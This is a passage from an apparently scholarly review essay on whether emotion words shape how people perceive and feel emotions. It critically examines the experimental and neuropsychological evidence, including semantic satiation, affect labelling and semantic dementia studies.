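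Studying people who speak both Swedish and English could help show which aspect of a word has the effect. For a Swede who learned English at school, "ilska" and "anger" mean nearly the same thing but sound different, and she learned "ilska" many years earlier. If both words helped her equally with angry faces, the benefit would probably come from their shared meaning. If only "ilska" helped, the word she knew when she formed the concept might have a special role, although she might also just understand that word faster.

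Supplying a word doesn't always help. In the last experiment of her thesis, Portch had people repeat an emotion word or a neutral one and then decide whether a very briefly presented face showed any emotion. Emotion words gave them no advantage, even when they fitted the expression closely. People only had to detect emotion in this task, not identify which emotion it was. Words may help people tell anger from disgust without helping them tell a scowl from a blank face.

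### Seeing anger and judging that someone is angry

In *Cognition Does Not Affect Perception* (2016), Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued that experiments said to show that thoughts, words or wishes change what people see have usually shown a change in something else, such as what people judge, remember or pay attention to. Someone's judgment of an object can change while the object looks the same. A shopper who learns that a coat cost $2,000 may decide that it is beautifully made, but the coat probably looks just as it did before.

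Most of the experiments with emotion words are open to this objection. Deciding whether a face fits the word "fear", or whether two strangers feel the same way, takes judgment even if the viewer doesn't name the emotion. Satiation could make that judgment harder without changing how the viewer sees the face. In other experiments, people pick out a face they saw earlier. Firestone and Scholl warn specifically about such recognition experiments, because recognising something involves comparing what one sees with what one remembers, and a word could affect the memory alone.

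Study 2 of Gendron and colleagues comes closest to meeting the objection, because judging the distance between someone's eyes doesn't require judging emotion or deliberately remembering anything. But attention could still explain the result. A student who has just said "disgust" 30 times may look at a different part of the first face, perhaps the nose instead of the eyes, than one who has been saying "future". She would then take in different information from the same photograph, and the face would prime her less when she saw it again. Firestone and Scholl don't count such a shift in attention as thought changing perception, for much the same reason that they wouldn't count turning one's head. Eye tracking would help to test this explanation, although people can also shift their attention without moving their eyes.

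Constructionists could reply that this puts the boundary between perception and judgment in the wrong place for emotion. On their theory, seeing a man as angry means interpreting his scowl using what one knows about anger, and the scowl need not look any deeper or darker. They therefore predict an effect on fast, unreflective interpretation, even if Firestone and Scholl would call it judgment. This is a reasonable defence of the claim about perceiving emotion, but it doesn't support the bolder claim in the title of the 2012 article that words shape percepts. Gendron and colleagues explicitly apply that claim to visual representations.

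These experiments bear mainly on the communicative reading. If words only reported emotions that people had already recognised, a word they don't need for their answer shouldn't affect how fast they judge the distance between someone's eyes. But Gendron and colleagues found that it did. Their result would be much more persuasive if other researchers replicated it in an experiment that also showed why priming disappeared when the emotion word was fully available.

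The experiments can't show whether words cause changes in perception or help constitute it. A word that only calls up knowledge or directs attention could produce the same differences of a few dozen milliseconds as a word that is part of the perception.

The satiation results count somewhat against the strongest constitutive claim, that nobody can see a specific emotion without the word. In Study 1 of the 2006 paper, people who had satiated an emotion word still correctly accepted a matching face 94% of the time and rejected a mismatching one 92% of the time. Someone who could see only that a face was unpleasant would often have mistaken anger for fear. Lindquist and colleagues could answer that satiation weakens a word without removing it, and Portch's finding that "sad" still helped after 30 repetitions suggests they would be right. But if satiation only weakens a word, we can learn less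 from it about what emotion perception would be like without words.

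## Do words change what a person feels?

The satiation experiments used photographs of posed faces. The people in them may not have felt afraid or angry, and the students looking at them weren't meant to feel anything. Even a flawless experiment of this kind would show only how words affect the way people interpret someone else's emotions. If having trouble accessing the word "fear" makes an onlooker slower to notice that a roller coaster rider is frightened, that doesn't change how frightened the rider is.

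Constructionists think people use the same process to feel an emotion and to see one in someone else, so for them a finding about faces makes a similar finding about feelings more likely. Basic emotion theorists have no reason to draw that inference. They can say that an onlooker has to work out an emotion from outward signs, and may well use words to do it, whereas the person feeling the emotion simply has it. West and colleagues, who favour the theory of constructed emotion, acknowledge that researchers have done much less to test what happens to people's own emotions when they can't use emotion concepts.

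Felt emotion is also harder to measure. The easiest way to find out whether someone is afraid is to ask her, but the question contains the word "afraid". Several experimenters have therefore measured choices, blood flow or brain activity instead.

### Fear after a story about fear

Lindquist and Barrett reported the best-known test in *Constructing Emotion* (2008). They showed 108 students a photograph of two men talking, one leaning back with wide eyes and the other leaning forward with a clenched fist. Some students told a story about the frightened man and others about the angry one. A third group saw a cropped version and made up a conversation about the trees of New England.

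The students then listened to music while imagining a scene. For half, both were meant to be unpleasant and arousing, and they continued until they had reported feeling that way for four or five minutes. The rest heard neutral music and imagined a neutral scene. Finally, everyone read a list of 50 risky activities, such as regularly cycling without a helmet, and marked the ones they would be likely to do. Lindquist and Barrett reasoned that someone who felt bad and had fear in mind would experience the world as threatening and so avoid risks.

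| Story told beforehand | Risky activities accepted after unpleasant music | After neutral music |
|---|---|---|
| About the frightened man | 20.50 | 23.61 |
| About the angry man | 26.16 | 21.72 |
| About trees | 25.72 | 22.56 |

The students who had both the fear story and the unpleasant music accepted the fewest risks, as predicted. The statistical support for this is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Lindquist and Barrett call the interaction between story and music significant, but it just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.058). They rely on a planned comparison within that interaction, for which they report F = 7.41 and p < 0.01. But given their figure for the whole interaction, no comparison within it could have an F above 5.86 or a p below about 0.02.

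Unpleasant music lowered the number of risks by about 3 among students who had told the fear story, but raised it by about 4 after the anger story and 3 after the story about trees. More than half of the contrast therefore comes from people who became bolder when they felt bad, which Lindquist and Barrett had not predicted.

The researchers sensibly never asked anyone about fear, because the question might have interfered with the effect of the story, but the evidence that people felt fear therefore depends on their responses to a list of hypothetical risks. The link between fear and caution is not always reliable. In *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* (2021), fearful people were more cautious when they immersed themselves in a risky decision, but took more risks when they mentally stepped back from it. That study measured how fearful people generally are, so it doesn't show that a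 passing fright would work the same way.

The students in the experiment looked at a man's posture and made up a story, which on average contained about five fear-related words or phrases, such as "wide eyes" and "get away". Frye and Lindquist describe the experiment as showing the effect of access to the word "fear", but the students weren't given a word. Lindquist and Barrett's term, "conceptual knowledge", fits the procedure. If the result holds up, it supports the claim that knowledge about fear affects how people interpret feeling bad. That knowledge might not have to come from words, since a silent film of the same man might have had the same effect.

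It also doesn't show that the knowledge became part of the students' fear, because thinking about fear might have triggered fear in people who were already uneasy. Lindquist and Barrett checked one version of this possibility by asking what the students had imagined during the music. Those who had told the fear story didn't describe more frightening scenes than the others, so the story probably hadn't just led them to relive an old fright, though it could still have triggered a new one.

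### Anger with and without a questionnaire

If words only report emotions, asking people how they feel should make no difference to their bodies. Kassam and Mendes (2013), in *The Effects of Measuring Emotion*, tested this with 112 people and included 102 in the analysis. Participants counted backwards from a five-digit number in steps of 7 or 13 while an experimenter criticised them over an intercom. She tried to provoke anger in some by sounding annoyed and incompetent, and shame in others by giving the same criticism warmly, so that it was harder to dismiss. A control group did the sums alone with a computer.

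Before and after the sums, half the participants rated themselves on 14 words, including "angry" and "ashamed", and on statements such as "I am losing my temper". The others answered the same number of questions about their use of technology. Kassam and Mendes then measured everyone's circulation during a memory test with a neutral experimenter.

Among the people she had angered, those who hadn't reported their feelings were pumping 1.74 litres of blood a minute more than at rest, compared with 0.35 litres more for those who had, a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations. The blood vessels of those who had reported their feelings had tightened, while the others' had relaxed. Reporting made no significant difference to people in the shame or control groups.

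This fits poorly with the communicative reading, at least for anger. But it is hard to say why the questionnaire had this effect. It combined many emotion words with questions about whether people felt small or wanted to argue, and Kassam and Mendes acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the two. Their preferred explanation is that the questionnaire made angry people brood. Shame already involves a lot of brooding, which would explain why the questionnaire added nothing to it. They also mention that the questions may have changed the feeling by giving it a context. This is closer to constructionism but doesn't predict the difference between anger and shame.

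Each group had only 15 to 19 people. Observers who watched silent videos of the participants saw no effect of the questionnaire on behaviour and couldn't reliably tell the angry group from the ashamed one. The questionnaire may have changed how the body responds during anger without turning anger into anything else.

### Does naming a feeling calm it?

Research often finds that putting a bad feeling into words, known as affect labelling, makes it less intense, though many people expect that dwelling on the feeling will make it worse. In "Putting Feelings into Words" (2007), the neuroscientist Matthew Lieberman and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at emotional faces. When people chose an emotion word for the face, their amygdala was less active than when they chose a name that fitted the sex of the person pictured. The amygdala is a pair of small structures deep in the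 brain that respond to threats and other things that matter to a person. An area of the right prefrontal cortex involved in self-control became more active at the same time.

These people were labelling someone else's expression, but later work came closer to studying felt emotion. In the four studies of *Subjective responses to emotional stimuli during labeling, reappraisal, and distraction* (2011), Lieberman and colleagues found that labelling reduced people's distress at unpleasant pictures about as much as distraction or deliberately rethinking what the picture meant. Even after labelling had made them feel better, participants predicted that it would make them feel worse next time. Labelling also reduced the pleasure people got from pleasant pictures, so it seems to dampen feelings generally.

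Katharina Kircanski and colleagues (2012) asked people with a fear of spiders to approach a live tarantula. A week later, those who had described their fear aloud sweated less near another tarantula than those who had used other techniques, although they didn't say they were less afraid. The communicative reading would lead us to expect the opposite, a change in what people report but not in their bodies. Outside the laboratory, Twitter users' negative feelings also fell quickly after they posted about them. But people may well post when they feel worst, and they would then have recovered anyway.

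Some studies have found that labelling increases the amygdala's response to unpleasant things, some that it reduces the response, and some that it has no effect (Lin, Jin and Jin, 2026, *Affect Labeling During Pictorial Encoding Enhances Their Recognition and Reduces Amygdalar Responses*). In that paper's experiment, 37 students saw each picture for one second and either classed it as negative or neutral, said whether it contained a person, or just looked. Classing unpleasant pictures by emotion raised the amygdala's response to them. When the students saw the same pictures again soon afterwards, the response was lower than for pictures they hadn't classed in this way, and about the same as for neutral ones. Timing may explain the conflicting results. In an earlier study by Lin and another colleague, which recorded the brain's electrical activity, labelling increased the response to unpleasant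 pictures for the first three or four seconds and reduced it after that.

The students in this experiment used no specific emotion words. "Negative" and "neutral" describe affect, which constructionists think people have without emotion concepts. Knowles (2017), in *Affect labeling of discrete negative emotions as a mechanism of emotion regulation*, notes that labels unrelated to the emotional content have worked in some experiments as well as related ones. If calming doesn't depend on finding the right emotion word, shifting attention or exercising some self-control would be enough to explain it, and we can't learn much from it about whether that word is part of the emotion.

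### Does naming make a feeling harder to change?

Therapists often ask patients to identify what they feel before they try to change it. Nook, Satpute and Ochsner (2021), in *Emotion Naming Impedes Both Cognitive Reappraisal and Mindful Acceptance Strategies*, found that naming an emotion first can make it harder to change. In their first study, 80 people rated their reactions to 24 disturbing photographs and then saw the photographs again. On the second viewing, a quarter of the people simply looked, a quarter said aloud the main emotion they felt, a quarter invented a story that made the picture less upsetting, and a quarter named their emotion and then invented a story.

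On a seven-point scale, inventing a story reduced unpleasant feeling by 1.66 points on average, but by only 0.63 among people who had named their emotion first, a large difference of 1.21 standard deviations. Naming an emotion without trying to change it had no detectable effect.

But everyone had 12 seconds per picture, so people who named their emotion had less time to think of a story. In the second study, the 60 participants had six seconds to look at the picture or name their emotion, then six seconds to regulate it. Some regulated by inventing a story and others by accepting the feeling and letting it pass. Naming still interfered with both, but the effects were about half as large (0.63 and 0.58 standard deviations), or roughly a quarter of a point on the scale. Some of the remaining effect might come from people who were told only to look but started on their story early.

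Nook and colleagues suggest that naming "crystallizes" affect, so that someone who says "disgust" settles on one interpretation of her reaction and finds it harder to think of another. They also offer the simpler explanation that finding a word takes effort and leaves people less willing to make another effort straight afterwards. Their studies can't separate the two, because participants named only emotions. If naming the objects in a photograph interfered just as much, there would be no reason to think the emotion word mattered.

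FORRT's online atlas of replications lists a successful replication of the main result by Bhalla (2023), in which naming interfered more for older adults than for younger ones. Ariely, Mokady and colleagues (2026), in *Affect Labeling and Reappraisal as an Emotion Regulation Strategy*, preregistered two further studies with 226 people in all. They suspected that the benefits of naming take time to appear, so they showed people the pictures again one or two days later. Naming again made it harder to feel better at the time. By the later session, ratings had returned to their starting level, with no sign of a delayed benefit.

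This makes it fairly safe to say that the effect is real and short-lived, but not that "crystallizes" explains it better than effort does. In their first study, Ariely and colleagues kept the original 12-second limit and had participants type the emotion, which probably takes longer than saying it.

### Fainter but more fixed

Naming a feeling could both weaken it and make it harder to change, because a feeling's strength is different from how easily it changes. The man whose sister suggested the word "dread" for his Sunday unease might feel a little calmer after agreeing with her, since he now knows what is wrong. He might also find it harder to believe that his stomach is tight because he ate too much at lunch.

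The experiments haven't yet shown the two effects together. In the 2021 studies, naming didn't calm people, and one group felt slightly worse, though not significantly. Nook and colleagues point out that people who choose a label from a list may think less about their reaction than people who come up with one, and that labelling a cockroach is different from labelling one's disgust at it. Timing may matter too. An earlier study of people with and without borderline personality disorder might have helped, since it found that labelling improved later regulation in one of the groups, but Nook and colleagues say it was the healthy group and Ariely and colleagues say it was the patients.

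Words could cause both effects without being part of the emotion. A word could calm someone by directing her attention, and could fix her interpretation just as publicly guessing the answer to a riddle makes it harder to think of a different one. Crystallising would support constructionism more if researchers showed that naming made the feeling itself more specific, for example if it made the bodily responses of people who said "disgust" less like those of people who said "fear". Ratings of how unpleasant a picture feels can't show this, because dread and vague unease may be equally unpleasant.

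These experiments also test the constitutive reading less directly than they seem to. Lindquist and Gendron hold that emotion words are implicitly available to healthy adults all the time. If so, the people who only looked at the photographs were already using emotion words silently, and speaking aloud added something else. So the constitutive reading can still be right even though naming alone changed nothing, and the finding that naming interfered with regulation doesn't support it.

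### Emotion words in the scanner

In 2017 Jeffrey Brooks, Lindquist and colleagues analysed 386 brain-imaging studies of emotion, comparing tasks that included emotion words, for instance in the instructions or as possible answers, with tasks that did not. Areas involved in retrieving meanings, such as the inferior frontal gyrus, were active more often when emotion words were present, while the amygdala was active more often when they were absent. General words such as "pleasant" did not have the same effect.

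The first finding isn't surprising, because people who have words to read will use the areas that process words. The amygdala finding is more interesting, because constructionists think the amygdala responds to uncertainty and that emotion words reduce uncertainty by clarifying what a sensation means. But the 386 studies weren't randomly assigned to include emotion words. Those that included them tended to ask people to think about and classify what they saw, while the others often asked people just to watch, so the task could explain the difference.

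Kent Lee and Satpute looked for brain activity that distinguishes emotion words when people are feeling little emotion. In *More than labels*, they had 25 people in a brain scanner rate ten words, such as "guilt" and "pride", for how pleasant or good they were. They then compared the pattern of activity for each word in one half of the session with the patterns for the same word and the other words in the other half. If a brain area's patterns for "guilt" resemble each other more than they resemble its patterns for "pride", the area carries information that distinguishes the two words.

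Many brain areas carried this information. When the researchers divided them into 27 regions and controlled for the words' pleasantness and length, 22 regions still carried it. These included the anterior temporal lobes, which are important for word meaning, and parts of the cingulate cortex, but not the left inferior frontal gyrus, a classic language area. Many of the areas overlapped with those that other researchers have used to identify which emotion a person is feeling. Lee and Satpute suggest that those researchers may partly have been detecting word meanings.

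Overlap doesn't show that word meanings are part of emotions, though the warning is fair. The same patch of motor cortex is active when someone signs a cheque and when she waves, but waving is not part of signing. A brain area a couple of centimetres across contains many millions of neurons, which may do different things on different occasions. It would be stronger evidence if a computer trained to recognise the pattern of brain activity for the word "fear" could then pick out people who were afraid.

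Even that would leave several explanations open. Reading "guilt" may remind people of feeling guilty, in which case the shared pattern reflects the feeling. Being afraid may bring the word "fear" to people's minds as a side effect, especially in an experiment where they will be asked about it. And because Lee and Satpute used one word for each emotion, part of the pattern for "guilt" could reflect the word's spelling or sound. Using several synonyms for each emotion would help separate these from the word's meaning.

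### People who can't tell what they feel

People with alexithymia have trouble identifying and describing their own feelings. The name comes from Greek words meaning roughly "no words for emotion", but many people with alexithymia have a good vocabulary. Someone may know what "anger" means, apply the word correctly to her brother, and still be unable to say whether she is angry or tired. This counts against the deterministic reading, because knowing the words isn't enough for her to identify what she feels. A common explanation is that people with alexithymia have poor interoception.

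The psychologist Hannah Hobson and her colleagues have proposed that language difficulties are another route to alexithymia. In their 2018 study of 129 people with penetrating brain injuries, those who were worse at naming ordinary objects also had more difficulty identifying their feelings. Children with language impairments may be at risk as well. But when Hobson and others pooled the available studies in 2022, they found no general link between language ability and alexithymia outside groups with a medical condition such as developmental language disorder or brain injury.

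Like the children who had little access to language, people with a language impairment may have less specific emotions, or they may only have more trouble recognising and reporting them. Questionnaires are poorly suited to telling these possibilities apart, because most ask people to judge in words how well they understand their own feelings.

Frye and Lindquist cite a study in which adults who used emotion words more precisely in daily life also had more distinct patterns of bodily response during emotional episodes. Perhaps precise words help to produce distinct responses, or perhaps people whose bodies respond more distinctly find it easier to tell their feelings apart. If researchers found that people with language-related alexithymia also had less distinct bodily responses, and that learning emotion words made those responses more distinct, the first explanation would become much more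 likely. That would still be evidence that words cause changes in emotion, rather than that they help constitute it.

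## What happens to emotion when brain damage takes words or their meanings away?

Semantic satiation weakens a word for a few seconds at most, whereas a stroke or dementia can take words away for years. Adults who lose words this way learned their emotion concepts long before, so they offer the best chance to see whether a concept remains after its word is lost. But brain damage rarely affects only words.

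People with semantic dementia gradually lose concepts, so they have trouble with pictures as well as words. The disease destroys tissue at the front of the temporal lobes, often more on the left. Patients typically lose the ability to tell a lion from a tiger, then a cat from a dog, and eventually an animal from a plant.

Semantic aphasia follows a stroke in the left hemisphere. Patients still have their concepts but can't reliably retrieve the part of a concept they need. Lanzoni, Thompson and colleagues (2019) note in *Emotion and location cues bias conceptual retrieval* that these patients can name pictures almost perfectly if someone gives them a cue to how the word sounds. The same cue doesn't restore naming in people with semantic dementia, because they have lost the knowledge that the word would express.

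In anomia, a naming disorder, people mainly lose the ability to produce words. They may still know what a kettle is for and recognise the word when they hear it.

| Reading | Semantic dementia | Semantic aphasia | Naming disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicative | Patients mislabel emotions but still tell them apart | Patients mislabel emotions but still tell them apart | Patients can't name emotions but still tell them apart |
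| Causal, through learning | Patients lose specific emotions along with the concepts | Patients struggle, and a word helps no more than another good cue | Patients tell emotions apart normally |
| Causal, through access | Patients lose specific emotions, and words don't bring them back | Patients struggle, and words help | Patients are slower or less precise, and other cues help |
| Constitutive of concepts | Patients lose specific emotions, and words don't bring them back | Patients struggle, and other cues can't fully replace the word | Patients lose specific emotions if the word is truly gone |

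Semantic dementia can therefore count against the communicative reading, but the other three readings predict much the same thing about it.

### Piles of faces

*Emotion Perception, but not Affect Perception, Is Impaired With Semantic Memory Loss* (Lindquist, Gendron and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known study of emotion in semantic dementia. Lindquist and her colleagues tested three patients, EG (a man of 70), FZ (a man of 64) and CP (a woman of 53). All three had damage concentrated at the tip of the left temporal lobe, and they did well enough on tests of reasoning and vision to rule out the most obvious other explanations.

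Each patient received a stack of photographs of people who were scowling, pouting, wrinkling their noses, opening their eyes wide, smiling or looking neutral. Without mentioning any emotion words, the researchers asked the patients to sort the photographs into "meaningful" piles that each contained only one type of picture. For comparison, 44 healthy older adults did the same task.

EG made three piles and called them "happy", "nothing" and "rough". FZ made four, calling three of them "happy", "normal" and "sad" and using several names for the fourth, including "sad" and "mad". CP also made four, which she called "funny/happy", "regular", "not up" and "really not up at all". All but two of the healthy adults made at least six piles. The patients rarely confused smiling faces with unpleasant ones, but they often put different unpleasant expressions in the same pile. EG did so with 47% of all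 the photographs, FZ with 44% and CP with 36%, compared with 22% for the healthy adults.

Further tests showed that the patients could see the differences between the faces. EG made no mistakes when he matched the photographs to six sample expressions posed by one woman, and FZ and CP also did better with these samples than without them. FZ and CP sorted the photographs by person without error, so they understood how to sort. But when the researchers labelled the piles with emotion words, CP asked, "What is anger?" Telling the patients that anger is what people feel when someone does something bad to them didn't help.

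Lindquist and colleagues concluded that the patients perceived affect in faces but not specific emotions. This is hard to reconcile with the communicative reading, because the patients could have sorted the faces without naming anything.

### Were there simply too few piles?

Sauter (2018) was not persuaded, pointing out in *Is there a role for language in emotion perception?* that only two of the three patients confused unpleasant faces more than the healthy adults did. The result for the third patient, CP, fell just short of significance (p = 0.058), even on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction and so is easier to pass.

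Sauter also suspected that the patients made more errors because they made fewer piles, and the arithmetic supports this. CP and FZ each sorted 36 photographs, six of each expression, and the researchers counted a photograph as an error if it didn't show the most common expression in its pile. Anyone who makes only four piles must therefore make at least 12 errors, and CP made 14. The healthy adults averaged 7.8 piles, so most of them could in principle have made no errors.

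Lindquist and colleagues can reply that making few piles was itself the symptom. They also asked FZ and CP to sort the photographs into six numbered piles. CP used all six and FZ used five, but each made errors on 39% of the photographs, far more than the number of piles made unavoidable. This result is the best answer to Sauter's objection, though it would be stronger if the healthy adults had done the same task.

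Sauter's remaining complaint was that healthy adults who sort six expressions into an average of 7.8 piles aren't seeing the categories the researchers intended. In a later study with similar photographs, 33 healthy people made 5.7 piles on average. But they sorted only 63% of the faces correctly, so the expressions still weren't very clear.

The 2014 paper also understates how much emotion words may have helped FZ. FZ's errors fell from 44% without labels to 31% with them, about the same rate as the healthy adults, who sorted without labels. Part of this improvement came from making six piles instead of four, and FZ made only three fewer errors with words than with numbers. Still, the result is somewhat at odds with the conclusion that emotion words meant nothing to these patients. CP barely improved, from 39% to 36%.

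It is also unclear how the patients separated pleasant faces from unpleasant ones. Constructionists usually say that the patients were detecting affect, which needs no concept. But if semantic dementia destroys narrow concepts before broad ones, "unpleasant" might be a broad concept that the patients hadn't lost yet. Lindquist and colleagues suggest following patients for longer. If patients eventually lose the ability to tell pleasant from unpleasant faces too, that ability probably depended on concept knowledge.

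### Larger groups of patients

In *When affect overlaps with concept*, Bertoux, Duclos and colleagues (2020) tested 16 people with semantic dementia on their knowledge of emotion concepts and, separately, on recognising emotions in faces. According to Frye and Lindquist, patients had to give a synonym for each of "anger", "pride", "surprise" and "embarrassment", match each to a similar word, and describe and choose situations in which someone would feel it. They also chose one of ten emotion words for each face. The patients did worse than healthy people on both kinds of test, and those who knew least about the emotions were worst at recognising them.

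This is what constructionists would expect. But both kinds of test required words, so patients who had trouble with the words would do badly on both. Patients in a later stage of the disease would also tend to score lower on everything.

Miller, Hsieh and colleagues (2011), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, tried to separate trouble with language from trouble with emotion. They compared 12 people with semantic dementia, 17 with behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia (which mainly changes personality and conduct), 20 with Alzheimer's disease and 36 healthy people on three tests of facial emotion. The three patient groups did about equally badly. Language problems accounted for the semantic dementia group's low scores on the two tests with verbal labels, as the communicative reading would predict. But after adjustment for language, every patient group was still impaired on at least one test,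 which for the semantic dementia group must have been the one that required matching emotions. The language measures also don't separate losing words from losing concepts, because someone with semantic dementia may fail to name a kettle because she no longer knows what it is.

*Discrete Neural Correlates for the Recognition of Negative Emotions* (Kumfor, Irish and colleagues, 2013) gives more reason to doubt that lost words explain lost emotions. It compared 11 people with semantic dementia, 18 with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia, 11 with progressive nonfluent aphasia and 27 healthy people. Nonfluent aphasia makes speech slow and effortful but largely spares comprehension. On a picture-naming test, the semantic dementia group scored 5 on average, the other patient groups about 20 and the healthy people 27. But the three patient groups did not differ significantly on any emotion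 when they chose one of six words for each of 60 faces.

| Faces recognised correctly | Healthy people | Semantic dementia | Behavioural variant | Nonfluent aphasia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 83% | 60% | 58% | 56% |
| Disgust | 86% | 52% | 57% | 73% |
| Fear | 71% | 44% | 28% | 49% |
| Sadness | 83% | 59% | 59% | 62% |

Someone who could see only that a face was unpleasant, and guessed among the four unpleasant emotions, would be right about 25% of the time. The people with semantic dementia did much better, so they were not relying on affect alone. However, Kumfor and colleagues excluded anyone who couldn't understand the six words, so they may have excluded the patients who had lost the most.

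When the researchers exaggerated the expressions by computer, people with nonfluent aphasia no longer differed significantly from healthy people. People with semantic dementia still differed, and recognised only 47% of disgusted faces, compared with 89% in the nonfluent group. Difficulty in speaking is therefore a poor explanation of why people with semantic dementia struggle to recognise emotions. Losing word meanings could explain it, but so could losing knowledge of emotion that doesn't depend on words.

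The same study links poor recognition of fear to shrinkage of the right amygdala, and poor recognition of disgust to shrinkage of the left insula. Kumfor and colleagues took this as support for the view that basic emotions have partly separate brain systems, but none of the links remained statistically significant after full correction for the number of brain locations they tested. Lindquist and colleagues replied that the analysis looked for damage linked to poor recognition of one emotion after allowing for recognition of the others, so it would miss an area needed to recognize all of them. In their view, the amygdala and insula could supply particular kinds of knowledge, which the anterior temporal lobe combines.

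Which side of the brain is damaged also matters. *A tale of two hemispheres* compared 12 people whose semantic dementia mainly affected the left side with 10 in whom it mainly affected the right. The people with damage on the right were worse at recognising happy and angry faces, and their difficulty with anger remained after the researchers allowed for differences in general knowledge and face perception. This is the opposite of what we would expect if lost words were the main problem, because in most people language depends chiefly on the left hemisphere. The two groups did equally well with videos that provided more context.

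### Lost words or lost concepts?

All these studies of semantic dementia are confounded because the patients lose emotion words and emotion concepts together, which doesn't show that the concepts depend on the words. For example, CP's question about the word "anger" suggests that she no longer knew what anger is. A person who didn't know this might confuse scowls with pouts even if words had never contributed to that knowledge.

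Lindquist and colleagues mostly respect this distinction. Their title refers to the loss of semantic memory, and they conclude that concept knowledge is necessary for perceiving specific emotions. West and colleagues likewise predict problems in semantic dementia because the disease damages conceptual knowledge. But Frye and Lindquist cite these patients as evidence that language has more than a trivial role in emotion, and that inference again assumes that the concepts depend on words.

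Almost all the evidence also concerns recognising emotion in other people's faces. Frye and Lindquist cite one study of felt emotion, in which people with damage to the temporal pole reported fewer episodes of anger, sadness and joy in daily life than healthy people. As with language impairments, they may have felt these emotions less often, or felt them just as often but recognised them less often.

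### Supplying the word in semantic aphasia

People with semantic aphasia should be more informative, because they still have the concepts that a word could help them retrieve. Souter, Lindquist and Jefferies (2021), in *Impaired emotion perception and categorization in semantic aphasia*, gave the sorting tasks to seven such patients and 33 healthy people over video calls. Without labels, the patients sorted 35% of the faces correctly on average, no better than the patients in the 2014 study, who scored 38%, 56% and 61%. So poor sorting alone doesn't show that someone has lost a concept.

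Emotion words raised accuracy by 20 percentage points in the patients and 10 in the healthy people, a significant difference. Sample faces didn't significantly help. Souter and colleagues suggest a causal explanation, that the words made the relevant concepts easier to access.

The procedure makes the result a little less clear. Everyone sorted the faces without labels before sorting them with words, so practice might have helped, and it might have helped the patients more. The faces also appeared one at a time in the task with words, instead of all at once. The sample faces weren't a fair substitute for words, since one more scowling face adds little to a stack of them. Pictures of an insult and a funeral would have better tested whether the patients needed words in particular.

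In a second experiment, six of the patients chose "angry", "happy" or "sad" for each face, sometimes after hearing an actor say "ba-ba-ba" in one of those tones. They were more accurate when the voice matched the face than when it didn't. Three of them mislabelled at least one voice when they heard it alone, but even they did better after a matching voice than after silence, so a wordless cue may also guide access to an emotion concept. Across the whole group, however, matching voices gave no significant advantage over silence.

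Three of the seven patients also showed some impairment on tests of planning and attention. They sorted faces by person about as well as healthy people did, but that task is easier because each person looks much the same from one photograph to the next.

### The man who couldn't sort colours

A man known as LEW comes closer to having lost words while keeping concepts. A stroke left him severely anomic. Davidoff and Roberson's *Preserved thematic and impaired taxonomic categorisation* reports that he could name only 4 of 30 animals and 1 of 11 basic colours. He said he knew the words for the other colours but couldn't say them. He still understood much of what he heard, and matched up to 37 of 40 spoken words to the right picture.

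Roberson, Davidoff and Braisby (1999) found in *Similarity and categorisation* that LEW was severely impaired at sorting colours or facial expressions into groups of his own choosing. But other tasks showed that he still had these categories. When he picked the odd one out of a set, he chose by category, even where the physical distances between the items favoured a different choice. He also found it harder to recognise an item he had seen before when the alternative came from the same category. According to Sauter, he did about as well as healthy people at picking the odd one out of a set of emotional faces and at judging whether two such faces were the same.

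At first sight this favours a causal reading. LEW had lost most of his naming but kept the boundaries between categories, and he apparently needed words only to use those boundaries deliberately. Davidoff and Roberson nevertheless argue that this kind of sorting depends on language. A row of colour chips can run from red to blue with each chip indistinguishable from the next. If the chips were grouped by similarity alone, each would have to go with its neighbour, and red and blue would end up in the same group. They conclude that the boundary must come from something other than perception, such as a name or a rule. The argument could apply to faces, which also change gradually from a scowl to a grimace of disgust. But a rule need not be a word, and LEW's performance on the odd-one-out task suggests that he still had the boundary even when he couldn't use it to sort.

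LEW's problem also went well beyond emotion. He couldn't sort simple drawings into circles, squares and triangles, even when the researchers told him to make those groups. Yet he was right all 16 times when asked which of two rectangles had the same proportions as a larger one. Sorting can be a strange task even for healthy people. Only two of ten men matched to LEW made the three groups of shapes unprompted, though nine did when asked for three groups.

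Lindquist and colleagues regard their own patients as a better test than LEW because LEW's memory for meanings was intact. They are a better test of whether people need emotion concepts, but that intact memory makes LEW the better test of whether people need emotion words. His case still isn't conclusive, because he recognised many words that he couldn't say, and the word "anger" may still have influenced him whenever he looked at a scowl.

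### Severe aphasia

People with global aphasia lose nearly all their ability to speak and to understand speech. In "Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather than Thought" (2024), Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson point out that some of them can still do arithmetic, reason about causes and work out what another person believes. A single clear success can show that a kind of thinking doesn't require language, but failures are harder to interpret because a large stroke damages much more than language. Brain imaging also supports this conclusion, since the areas that respond when healthy people understand or produce sentences are largely inactive while they solve these other kinds of problems.

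This evidence also counts against Davidoff and Roberson's claim about sorting. *The language network is not engaged in object categorization* reports two studies of people with aphasia, in which trouble with naming was not consistently related to how well they sorted objects into categories. In the accompanying imaging study, the language areas did not respond significantly while healthy people sorted objects.

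If someone without language can work out what another person believes, she may also be able to understand that a man who thinks a friend has cheated him will want to get even. But these results don't show that she can, and objects such as tools resemble each other more than constructionists think instances of anger do. People with aphasia also learned to talk before their strokes, so they can't show whether words were necessary for learning the concepts. Frye and Lindquist think emotional predictions begin in the default mode network, which is largely separate from the language areas that Fedorenko and her colleagues study. A stroke could therefore destroy a person's language and leave that network able to construct fear. Constructionists who make this argument can keep their claim about concepts, but they have to give up the claim that adults need words.

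Research on emotion in people with severe aphasia is scarcer, and most of it doesn't distinguish one unpleasant emotion from another. In "Lie Detection and Language Comprehension" (2000), Nancy Etcoff, Paul Ekman and colleagues showed videos of people who said they were enjoying a pleasant film, although some were watching a gruesome one. Viewers with aphasia who had trouble understanding sentences were better than healthy viewers at spotting the liars. They could evidently detect emotion in faces, but the task only required them to notice that someone felt bad.

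The neurologist Kurt Goldstein described brain-injured patients who became anxious, agitated or aggressive when they failed at a simple task. In 1972 Guido Gainotti found that these reactions were most common after damage to the left hemisphere, particularly in people with aphasia. A basic emotion theorist will say that these patients were obviously frightened or angry. A constructionist can answer that the patients felt intensely unpleasant affect and that the doctors supplied the words "anxious" and "aggressive".

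### The patient who would decide

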